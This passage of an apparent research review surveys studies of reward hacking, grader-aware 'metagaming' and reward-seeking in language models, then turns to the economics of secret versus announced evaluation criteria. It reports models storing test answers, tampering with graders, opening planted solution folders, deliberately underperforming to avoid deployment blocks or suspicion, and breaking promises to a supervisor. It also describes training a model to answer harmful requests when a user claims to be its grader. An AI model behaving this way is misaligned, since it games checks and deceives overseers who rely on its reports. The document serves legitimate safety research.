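| Deleted the test program | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The deletions were probably harmless tidying, since Gemini's solutions in those cases were correct. For the other nine problems, the tests contained errors or rejected some valid answers. Codex stored answers for four of these problems, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. Some of the nine were practically impossible to pass without storing answers.

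On the 145 problems, the three agents produced nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Only two were reward hacking. Three were heuristic, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Each honest attempt failed just one held-out test.

The tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed all tests, including the held-out ones, because the test cases covered those problems poorly. They missed two of its solutions with stored answers as well, which failed even the visible tests and so ended up in the class meant to be honest.

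The language-model judges did better than the held-out tests. Each judge received the problem and the agent's code, so it could detect a list of stored answers directly instead of inferring it from failed tests. On the 145 problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors. Gabor and colleagues therefore used a judge instead of held-out tests when they later compared more models. They still consider held-out tests useful as a first filter that takes little compute, and note that, unlike a judge, the tests are not easily misled by instructions planted in the code.

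The evidence for judges is limited because the comparison included only 12 real cases among 308 solutions. The researchers did not review every solution that passed all their checks, so they may have missed cases that the judges also missed. The comparison also used short contest programs, and other researchers have had less success with judges on larger codebases.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task in which a hidden check does prove cheating. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can change both. The visible reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

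The original test and the hidden check apply the same criteria, so an honest mistake fails both. A solution can pass one and fail the other only if the model has tampered with a file.

The researchers trained eight small open models with reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then repeated the training, but first showed models about 15,600 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, and they stayed in the data because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every example that earned the visible reward. Several previously honest models now learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever did. In the worst cases, the visible reward rose while the true reward collapsed.

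Khalifa and colleagues next gave some of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one might just have an honest bug, so the researchers used a language model to look for stored answers in the code. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

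These rates are approximate. The language model's agreement with human reviewers was between 0.60 and 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rates also leave out solutions that failed a visible test, and Gabor and colleagues found that some of those contain stored answers too.

### Planting the flaw in advance

With held-out tests, the overseer has to infer from a program's results how the agent produced it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting the flaws themselves and having a program record every use of them. They added a simulated file system to text-based games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. Depending on the game, the file system might contain the solution, game code with an exploitable bug, or an opponent's instructions that the agent could read or edit.

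Twelve models were tested on 21 games, in runs of three consecutive games. On average, models exploited a planted flaw in 17.2% of runs. The rate was 34.8% for bugs in the game code but only 3.8% for editing an opponent's instructions. A model's behaviour with one flaw poorly predicted its behaviour with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read its opponent's instructions but exploited bugs in 36% of runs, while GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of runs and exploited bugs in 28%.

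In further tests with five models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. An explicit ban reduced it but did not end it. Telling models they would be replaced if they lost made little difference. When models played a series of ten Wordle games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again, perhaps partly because they remembered where the solution was.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used the same method on 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. In each sandbox they placed a folder called "admin" that held a reference solution and the tests used for grading. A monitor recorded every access to these files. Five models attempted each task five times, each time with a different amount of information about the flaw, which produced 2,225 traces. In the 2,183 runs that finished, the models opened the files at these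 rates:

| What the prompt added | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 34.5% | 44.9% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
| There may be a flaw; avoid it | 15.9% | 25.0% | 11.8% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| There may be an information leak; avoid it | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
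| Do not read the "admin" folder | 0% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 16.3% |

The four models other than Gemini cheated less when they were given more information. Their combined rate fell from 33% without a warning to 18% with the vaguest one, 4% with a warning about a leak, and about 1% with either of the specific bans. Gemini opened the files more often after a vague warning than without one, and only the specific bans reduced its rate substantially.

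Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because designers usually don't know which flaws their tasks contain. A designer who knew which folder to name in the warning could remove that folder instead.

Part of the decline may come from clearer rules rather than greater honesty. The researchers say a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the files and doesn't forbid reading them. Without a warning, an agent could reasonably assume it was allowed to use the files. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The monitor recorded this the same way it would have recorded secret copying.

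A specific ban can also leave loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 considered whether it could still execute the files, because the prompt only forbade reading them.

The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor detects only the use of planted files. Results from other benchmarks confirm that one trap can't measure cheating in general. The researchers also tested the four models other than Gemini on EvilGenie, and each cheated in at most 2 of 100 samples. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, the same models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

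### When training optimises against the signal

Those benchmark studies measured cheating but did not train the models on the results. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined what happens when such signals determine the reward. The team trained coding agents to solve problems from real software projects, with a reward that depended on whether the finished code passed a set of tests.

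An agent could earn this reward by finding the project's original fix online and copying it. Even a held-out test would not detect this, because the copied code is correct. In one analysis, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts and passed the tests in 72.3% of those, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that tampered with the grading program passed 41.5% of the time. The Qwen Team attributes this lower rate to the many sandbox loopholes it had already closed, though agents may also tamper more often when they are stuck.

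As training continued, the pass rate stayed high while the share of attempts that passed without a known shortcut fell sharply. Passing the tests therefore became weaker evidence that the agent had solved the problem itself.

The team then added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, network access and file changes against a list of suspicious patterns. Attempts that matched a pattern earned less reward. These are the averages over three sets of test problems:

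| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

An overseer who saw only the test results would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor.

Once the monitor affects the reward, however, training can also favour shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor recognises 95 of them. If training reduces the recognised cases to 1 and leaves the other 5 unchanged, the agent cheats far less, but the monitor now detects only one case in six. If the agent then uses the unrecognised shortcuts more often, the number of cases the monitor detects will not change.

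So the Qwen Team kept updating the list. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviewed samples of recent attempts, and the team added any new shortcuts that kept appearing. The 0.6% in the table still covers only shortcuts on the list, because the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements.

Judges can weaken in the same way. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, rewarding them with a judge that based its scores on code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. This did not happen with a judge that used recordings of a program clicking and typing on the pages.

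Developers can fix some weaknesses before training starts. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own grading programs, found several ways to pass without doing the work, and blocked them. This helps against attacks people think of in advance.

Developers can also use a hidden signal to clean the training data instead of making it part of the reward. Khalifa and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen2.5-7B. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning brought the cheating rate below 20% on the number task, and the largest penalty reduced it from 38% to 15% on HumanEval. The model hardly ever cheated on the number task when they used the true reward once, to remove cheating examples before training. It also solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other method they tried.

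## Whether language models infer what their graders check

When a monitor affected their reward, the Qwen Team's coding agents learned to avoid the shortcuts on the monitor's list. They could have learned this without believing that a monitor existed. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can change what a model believes, so they can investigate whether a model believes it is being monitored and whether that belief affects its behavior.

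Suppose a coding model adds error handling to nearly every program it writes. Three claims might be true of it, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What it means for the coding model | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training fitted its behaviour to a hidden criterion | Its graders rewarded error handling, so the habit grew | The behaviour moves towards the criterion during training |
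| The model represents a grader | It has some notion of a process that scores its programs | Unprompted reasoning about grading, searches for grading files, or matching patterns in its internal activity |
| The model acts on its beliefs about the grader | It would drop the error handling if it came to believe the grader disliked it | An experiment that changes the belief but not the task |

A model's behaviour can fit a criterion that the model doesn't represent, as with Langlois and Everitt's nine-number policy. A language model can also follow a rule it can't report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to avoid certain ingredients in its answers about dishes. It complied 4% of the time before training and about 90% afterwards, whether it learned from examples or from rewards. Yet the average number of ingredients it could identify, out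 of five, fell from 0.48 to 0.16 with examples and to 0.07 with rewards. The model may still have represented the rule in a way it couldn't put into words, so the result doesn't show that a model can obey a rule without representing it.

### Reasoning about graders in OpenAI's o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, searched the written reasoning of the company's o3 model for mentions of graders. They studied versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

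Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario as presented. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. A model can metagame without being right and without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use. For example, a model metagames if it follows an instruction because it thinks an unmentioned monitor might catch a violation.

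One form of metagaming is recognising an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Over the capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment environments. In tests of engineering ability, the share in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test, and OpenAI's more recent training runs have also shown an increase.

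The model often speculated about hidden checks. In one test, it was given a software problem with no solution, and could either admit this or falsely claim success. It wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and detect how it had got around the requirements. In another test, it answered a survey about possible upgrades in private, then had to give a copy to a safety board that would refuse the upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, and then that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

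Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, although a model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has to report readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to fake them. The share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily over training, while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

However, the model's incentives affected how much it talked about being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the model a question-and-answer test in two versions. In one, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other, a score below the same threshold would block it. The model talked more about being evaluated as training went on only in the first version, even though it was openly told in both that it was in an evaluation.

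This is good evidence that o3 represented graders, but weaker evidence that those representations changed what it did. In the survey test, the model reasoned about more kinds of oversight as training progressed, while its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended about where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also couldn't tell from the reasoning why the model took those actions. The model often switched between several guesses about what was wanted, so the same text could support more than one explanation.

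The rates depend on what the readers recognise as metagaming. Later checkpoints increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, and noticing this took extensive manual reading. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

### What changed after safety training

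The released version of o3 had been through further training, including safety training. Its rates moved in different directions from those of the late checkpoint:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

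Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two possible explanations for the drop in Log Falsification. The model may have learned to report honestly for the intended reasons, so it no longer needed to think about who was checking. Or it may have learned to leave those thoughts out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. Both explanations predict honest reports and little mention of graders, so the figures are consistent with either. The impossible coding task shows that safety training didn't teach the model to stop writing about graders in every situation, but it could still have taught the model to stop in situations that resembled the training.

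An experiment could separate the two readings by making the model believe that its grader rewards false reports. A model that is honest for the intended reasons should stay honest, while one that fits its reports to its grader without saying so should start to lie. Reading more of the model's reasoning would not distinguish the two. Training a model against visible reasoning about graders may hide that reasoning instead of ending it, because the training can penalise only what the overseer detects.

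Visible metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures aren't comparable because they count different units and come from different models. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The low rates are consistent with the high rates in tests, because tests pose dilemmas that most users don't, such as choosing between faking a log and grounding an airline. The rates also exclude any metagaming the model didn't write down.

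### Graders the model does not mention

Other evidence comes from models' behaviour and internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several cases. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had gained access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately made its own solution worse, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Claude Mythos Preview was adapting to a check that might not have existed.

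Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

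The Fable 5 result is the most informative of these because the researchers intervened on the representation and saw an effect. It shows that the representation contributed to the model's reward, but not what the model believed about the grader or what it would have done if it had believed something else.

### Putting the grader's preference in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor in use. A high reward is not enough to show reward-seeking. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that only does what it believes the grader rewards will both be honest. The two models behave differently when they believe that the grader rewards something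 other than what their developers want.

Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may reason at length about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. Reward hacking differs from both, since a model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any beliefs about what determines its reward.

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to put the new information in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

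Højmark and colleagues tested this more systematically. They gave models short Python tasks and told them that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how much the models' coding style shifted with the grader's preference.

GPT-5.5, which had been through safety training, clearly followed the grader when the statement was in the developer's instructions. When the statement was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 moved towards the grader's style by 19 percentage points in one comparison and 40 in the other. With an added line that looked like the internal name of a test task, it instead moved slightly away from the grader in both, by 9 and 5 points.

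GPT-5.5's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the conflict was a trap. In such cases, a model may choose the users' style because it predicts that the real evaluators will reward that choice, so reward-seeking could look like indifference to graders. The prompt experiment therefore can't show how reward-seeking GPT-5.5 is, and the researchers did not test the model with the method they developed to avoid this problem.

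### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

That method is contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It changes a model's beliefs through further training, so the prompt used in the test need not mention a grader at all. Højmark and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They choose two authorities, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and a feature with two opposite forms. In Python, for example, a program can build a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop.
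2. They describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. From each description, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and papers. The documents cover what the authority wants, but not how AI models respond.
3. They train one copy of the model on both sets of documents.
4. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions.
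5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, leadership prefers loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, leadership prefers comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies follow the leadership more than the grader, the gap is negative. Reading a lot about comprehensions shouldn't by itself create a gap, because both copies read about both styles.

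The researchers added a second authority, in open conflict with the first, so that a model couldn't satisfy both. In their early experiments, they had taught models the preference of only one authority. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions to please the leadership. In the same way, a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

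The researchers tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the method was right about all three versions on only one of the four sets of tasks.

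They then applied it to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, using three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of ordinary programming exercises that the model solved over many steps.

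For these comparisons, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate. A style that a model already uses 90% of the time has little room to become more common, and log-odds correct for this. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as much as one from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. The trend was the same in percentage points.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

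Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a programming task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. With about 300 attempts in each condition, the copies broke the promise at these rates:

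| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The leadership's supposed wishes changed in the opposite direction from the grader's. A model that gave more weight to its developers' wishes than to the grader's would have broken more promises in the right-hand condition. The late checkpoint broke fewer, so its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The two checkpoints differed in the same way on a version of Log Falsification.

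The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it was given any documents. The belief that the grader rewards completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, and almost all of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general, which is a reason to compare the copies with each other rather than look at either rate alone.

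### After training that rewards cheating

Redwood Research had separately trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks the model could pass by editing the tests, and it learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared this version with the original. For comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In a similar pair based on another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the trained version.

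The documents did not mention editing tests, which is unrelated to coding style. If the training had taught the model only to edit tests, it would have had little reason to give more weight to a grader's preferences about loops. The increase suggests that the model learned something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference between the two pairs.

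### Other explanations for the gap

The late checkpoint might simply remember the documents better. When asked directly, all four o3 checkpoints could report the preferences they had learned, but later ones mentioned the documents more often while working. Among the attempts with the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned a learned preference rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest.

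Among attempts that recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew. But at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten sets did so, and on several sets none did. Better recall probably explains part of the growth, but the filtered data are too sparse to show how much.

The models also mentioned the grader's preference far more often than anyone else's, which they hardly mentioned. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks and used them, but showed no sign of remembering that the leadership wanted double ones. Its behaviour followed a belief about the grader, so it counts as reward-seeking. But a model that forgets what its developers want is a different problem from one that remembers and disregards it. In an example from the promise test, the model recalled both preferences, called its own plan a deception,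 and went ahead with it. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common each case is.

Finetuning may have changed the models in other ways. It sometimes made them produce garbled text, which the researchers discarded, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after finetuning. Nearly every result comes from a single training run per condition. In one check with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, five repeated runs gave final rates between 82% and 86%. Chance differences of that size couldn't produce a gap of 78 points, but the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so they look more consistent than fully independent runs would.

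A model could also recognise the documents as fiction and treat the situation as a test. The researchers searched about 80,000 attempts for signs of this and found one, in which a model wrote that the information about graders might be a "red herring". The search could detect such doubts only if the model wrote them down.

The two ways of changing beliefs gave different results for o3. With preferences in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints both followed the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more. Højmark and colleagues trust the document results more, because the late checkpoint metagames more, which makes its response to an explicit conflict harder to interpret. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt. Both points are reasonable. But the researchers also favour the document results because they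 show the expected increase, and matching expectations is not independent evidence for the increase.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from one training run. The promise test covered only two checkpoints, neither of which had received safety training. No one has yet reported running it on the released o3, where the results could help explain the drop in Log Falsification.

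### When the user claims to be the grader

Someone may also claim to be a model's grader. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b to respond to such a claim. In half of the training prompts, the user first wrote that they scored the model's answers, gave low scores to hedging and partial answers, and wanted the conversation kept secret. The model earned reward for answering harmful requests after this message and lost reward for answering them without it.

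Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the introduction. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the introduction and to fewer than 1% without it. The behaviour carried over to a reworded introduction that avoided the original key terms, so the model was responding to more than one fixed phrase. It carried over less to versions in which the user denied being a grader.

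In its reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers, the model gave the grader's wishes as a reason to comply. Before 22%, it noted that the conversation might be a test but still answered, so suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful.

This experiment shows that training can make a model's refusals depend on who it infers is scoring it. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model this way, and they deliberately rewarded the connection, so the result doesn't show that the model had this tendency before. The model's stated reasons may also not be its real ones. In their main experiments, they taught models a set of rules, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The reasoning before 92% of those models' harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. A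 model that has learned to answer requests that follow a certain introduction could likewise learn to cite the grader as an excuse.

### Wrong beliefs about graders

None of these experiments measured how accurately models infer what their real graders check. The documents described graders that don't exist, and the user who claimed to be a grader was part of the training prompt. A model may act on its beliefs about graders even if it can't work out what its real graders check.

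o3's reasoning contains many guesses that seem doubtful. In Log Falsification, o3 considered that the score might depend on how believable its answer was, or on certain keywords. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it might decide that it should follow every instruction when the test checks whether it refuses dangerous ones.

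During training, rewards tend to correct such mistakes, so a reward-seeking model's guesses should improve wherever the grader gives feedback. After deployment, there may be no feedback to correct a wrong guess about whether anyone is watching, so it can persist. In one of the tests, o3 was instructed not to write code for its calculations. It considered doing so anyway, reasoned that overseers could see the code run, and decided to obey. If it had believed that no one kept a record, the same reasoning would not have led it to obey.

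## Whether to tell the agent what is being checked

At the end of the last section, o3 followed an instruction because it reasoned that overseers could see its code run. An overseer might conclude that it is best to keep an agent guessing about what it checks. The idea is much older than AI. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace it back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject their exam would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. The argument has four premises:

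1. The agent would game a criterion it knew, raising its score without doing what the overseer wants.
2. The agent cannot cheaply work out a secret criterion.
3. Uncertainty makes the agent behave well everywhere.
4. The overseer can keep the secret.

Most research based on these premises is about people, such as employees, students and loan applicants. Much of it is by economists, who call the overseer the principal.

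### Better checks or secret checks

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* examined maths and reading tests in three US states. The tests covered some of the official standards and left out others in a predictable pattern, and students did better on the standards that were tested often. Ederer and colleagues describe law schools that created jobs for their own graduates, which raised the schools' employment figures and improved their place in a published ranking.

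But perhaps the problem is the criterion rather than its publication. If the ranking measured graduates' real prospects, a school could raise its score only by improving those prospects. On this view, the overseer should add better measurements and publish them all.

Economists have a test for which measurements are worth adding, called the informativeness principle. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who observes an outcome x but not the agent's effort a. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, and knows in advance how its pay will depend on what the two sides observe. A second signal y makes a better contract possible if and only if it carries information about effort that x does not. It is useless exactly when the joint probability of x and y has the form

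f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

because effort then affects only h, which doesn't contain y. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström gives the example of insurance against break-ins. If a customer's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect the damage, the size of the damage says nothing about the precautions. The insurer should then charge a fixed amount for any break-in and cover the rest. For a coding agent, held-out tests are informative because a program with stored answers can pass the visible ones. The time of day at which the tests run is not.

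The principle supports more checks but not secret ones, since the agent in the model knows how the signal affects its pay. Holmström also shows that pure randomisation doesn't help. Basing pay on a coin toss exposes the agent to risk without providing any information about its effort. Random inspections can help because they do provide such information. If an inspection measures effort precisely and the penalty can be high, even very rare inspections are enough.

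### Two tasks with secret weights

Better measurement doesn't always prevent gaming. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the principal measures both parts of a job, but the agent can still game any announced pay scheme.

The agent divides its effort between two tasks. One is λ times as hard for it as the other, and only the agent knows which. The principal wants both done and pays under a linear contract, with a fixed rate for each task. If the principal announces equal rates, the agent works only on the task it finds easier. The principal can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because no set of announced linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks (Lemma 2).

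In the opaque scheme, the principal announces two formulas and chooses between them at random, without telling the agent which one applies. One pays β per unit for the first task and kβ for the second, where k is below 1, and the other reverses the rates. A risk-averse agent will then do some of each task to protect itself against an unlucky draw. If it works on both, the difference D between its two efforts satisfies

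exp( rβ(1 − k)D ) = (λ − k) / (1 − kλ)

where r measures its aversion to risk. As an illustration, let λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0.5. With r = 8, the agent puts 0.39 units of effort into the easier task and 0.25 into the harder one. With r = 4, it puts in 0.46 and 0.18. With r = 1, it drops the harder task altogether.

Secrecy exposes the agent to more risk, and the principal has to compensate the agent for it, so secrecy isn't always worthwhile. Announcing the scheme is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for one task. If the principal values balance enough, secrecy is better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, when the agent is very risk-averse and the measurements are precise, or when measurement errors are tiny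 or nearly identical for both tasks. In these limiting cases, the principal does almost as well as if it knew the agent's preference.

The result depends on restricting pay to linear formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated announced formula could do better than the random scheme, but they consider such formulas too hard to describe and understand.

### Announced and secret patrols

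Uncertainty can also make an agent give up on good behaviour altogether. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams, which can cover only some topics, to speed patrols, which can cover only some roads.

Suppose the police patrol one of ten stretches of road, and a driver gains 10 from speeding on any stretch. Drivers know the fine and know that the patrol is equally likely to be on each stretch. If the location is secret, a fine of 150 amounts to an expected fine of 15 per stretch, so nobody speeds. A fine of 60 amounts to an expected 6, so everybody speeds everywhere. If the police announce the location, either fine stops speeding on that stretch and nowhere else.

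The police can also announce part of the truth, such as that the patrol is somewhere on the first five stretches. A fine of 60 then amounts to 12 on each of those five, which is enough to stop speeding there. The table shows on how many stretches drivers obey the limit:

| Fine | Exact location announced | "One of the first five" announced | Location secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
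| 150 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Complete secrecy therefore works only if the fine is above 100. Below that, it spreads the deterrent too thinly.

In an exam, the stretches are topics and speeding is skipping a topic. If the test covers one of ten topics and the penalty for having skipped it is 60, the expected penalty for skipping any one topic is 6 when the teacher doesn't announce which will be tested. A quick learner who saves only 4 by skipping a topic will therefore study all ten. A student who saves 10 will study none of them, but would study the tested topic if the teacher announced it. Lazear likewise concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard, and that a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

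### When people guess wrong

Even if the second premise is true, it may not help the overseer. People who don't know a criterion will guess, and acting on a wrong guess can do more damage than gaming. This problem arises in strategic classification, the study of programs that accept or reject people who can change their own data to get accepted. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards to look more creditworthy. If applicants know the criterion, the lender can predict their response and raise the threshold to allow for it.

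In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues asked what happens if the lender raises the bar but keeps it secret. In one of their simulations, applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and everyone with a score of 0 or more deserves a loan. Applicants will raise their score by up to 2 points to get one. The lender can therefore set the bar at 2, which all deserving applicants and no others can reach.

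Now suppose the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 1.9. Those with scores between 0 and 1.9 raise them to 1.9, and the lender rejects them all. It also rejects those between 1.9 and 2, who thought they had already passed. About 48% of all applicants lose a loan they deserved, although only 0.6% had original scores between the two bars. If applicants instead believe the bar is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1, who make up 4% of applicants, lose out, because they think the bar is out of reach.

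Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when its criterion is secret minus its error rate when the criterion is disclosed. They prove that secrecy increases the error rate whenever the share of people whose outcomes change because of wrong guesses about the criterion is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Using 20,222 records from the lending platform Prosper, they simulated applicants who learned about the criterion from other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096.

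Secrecy also affected applicants unequally, because those with few contacts on the platform had less to learn from. In one case, an applicant would have got a loan without changing anything. But the lender had rejected most of the applicant's contacts, which misled the applicant about the criterion, and the applicant made changes that led to a rejection.

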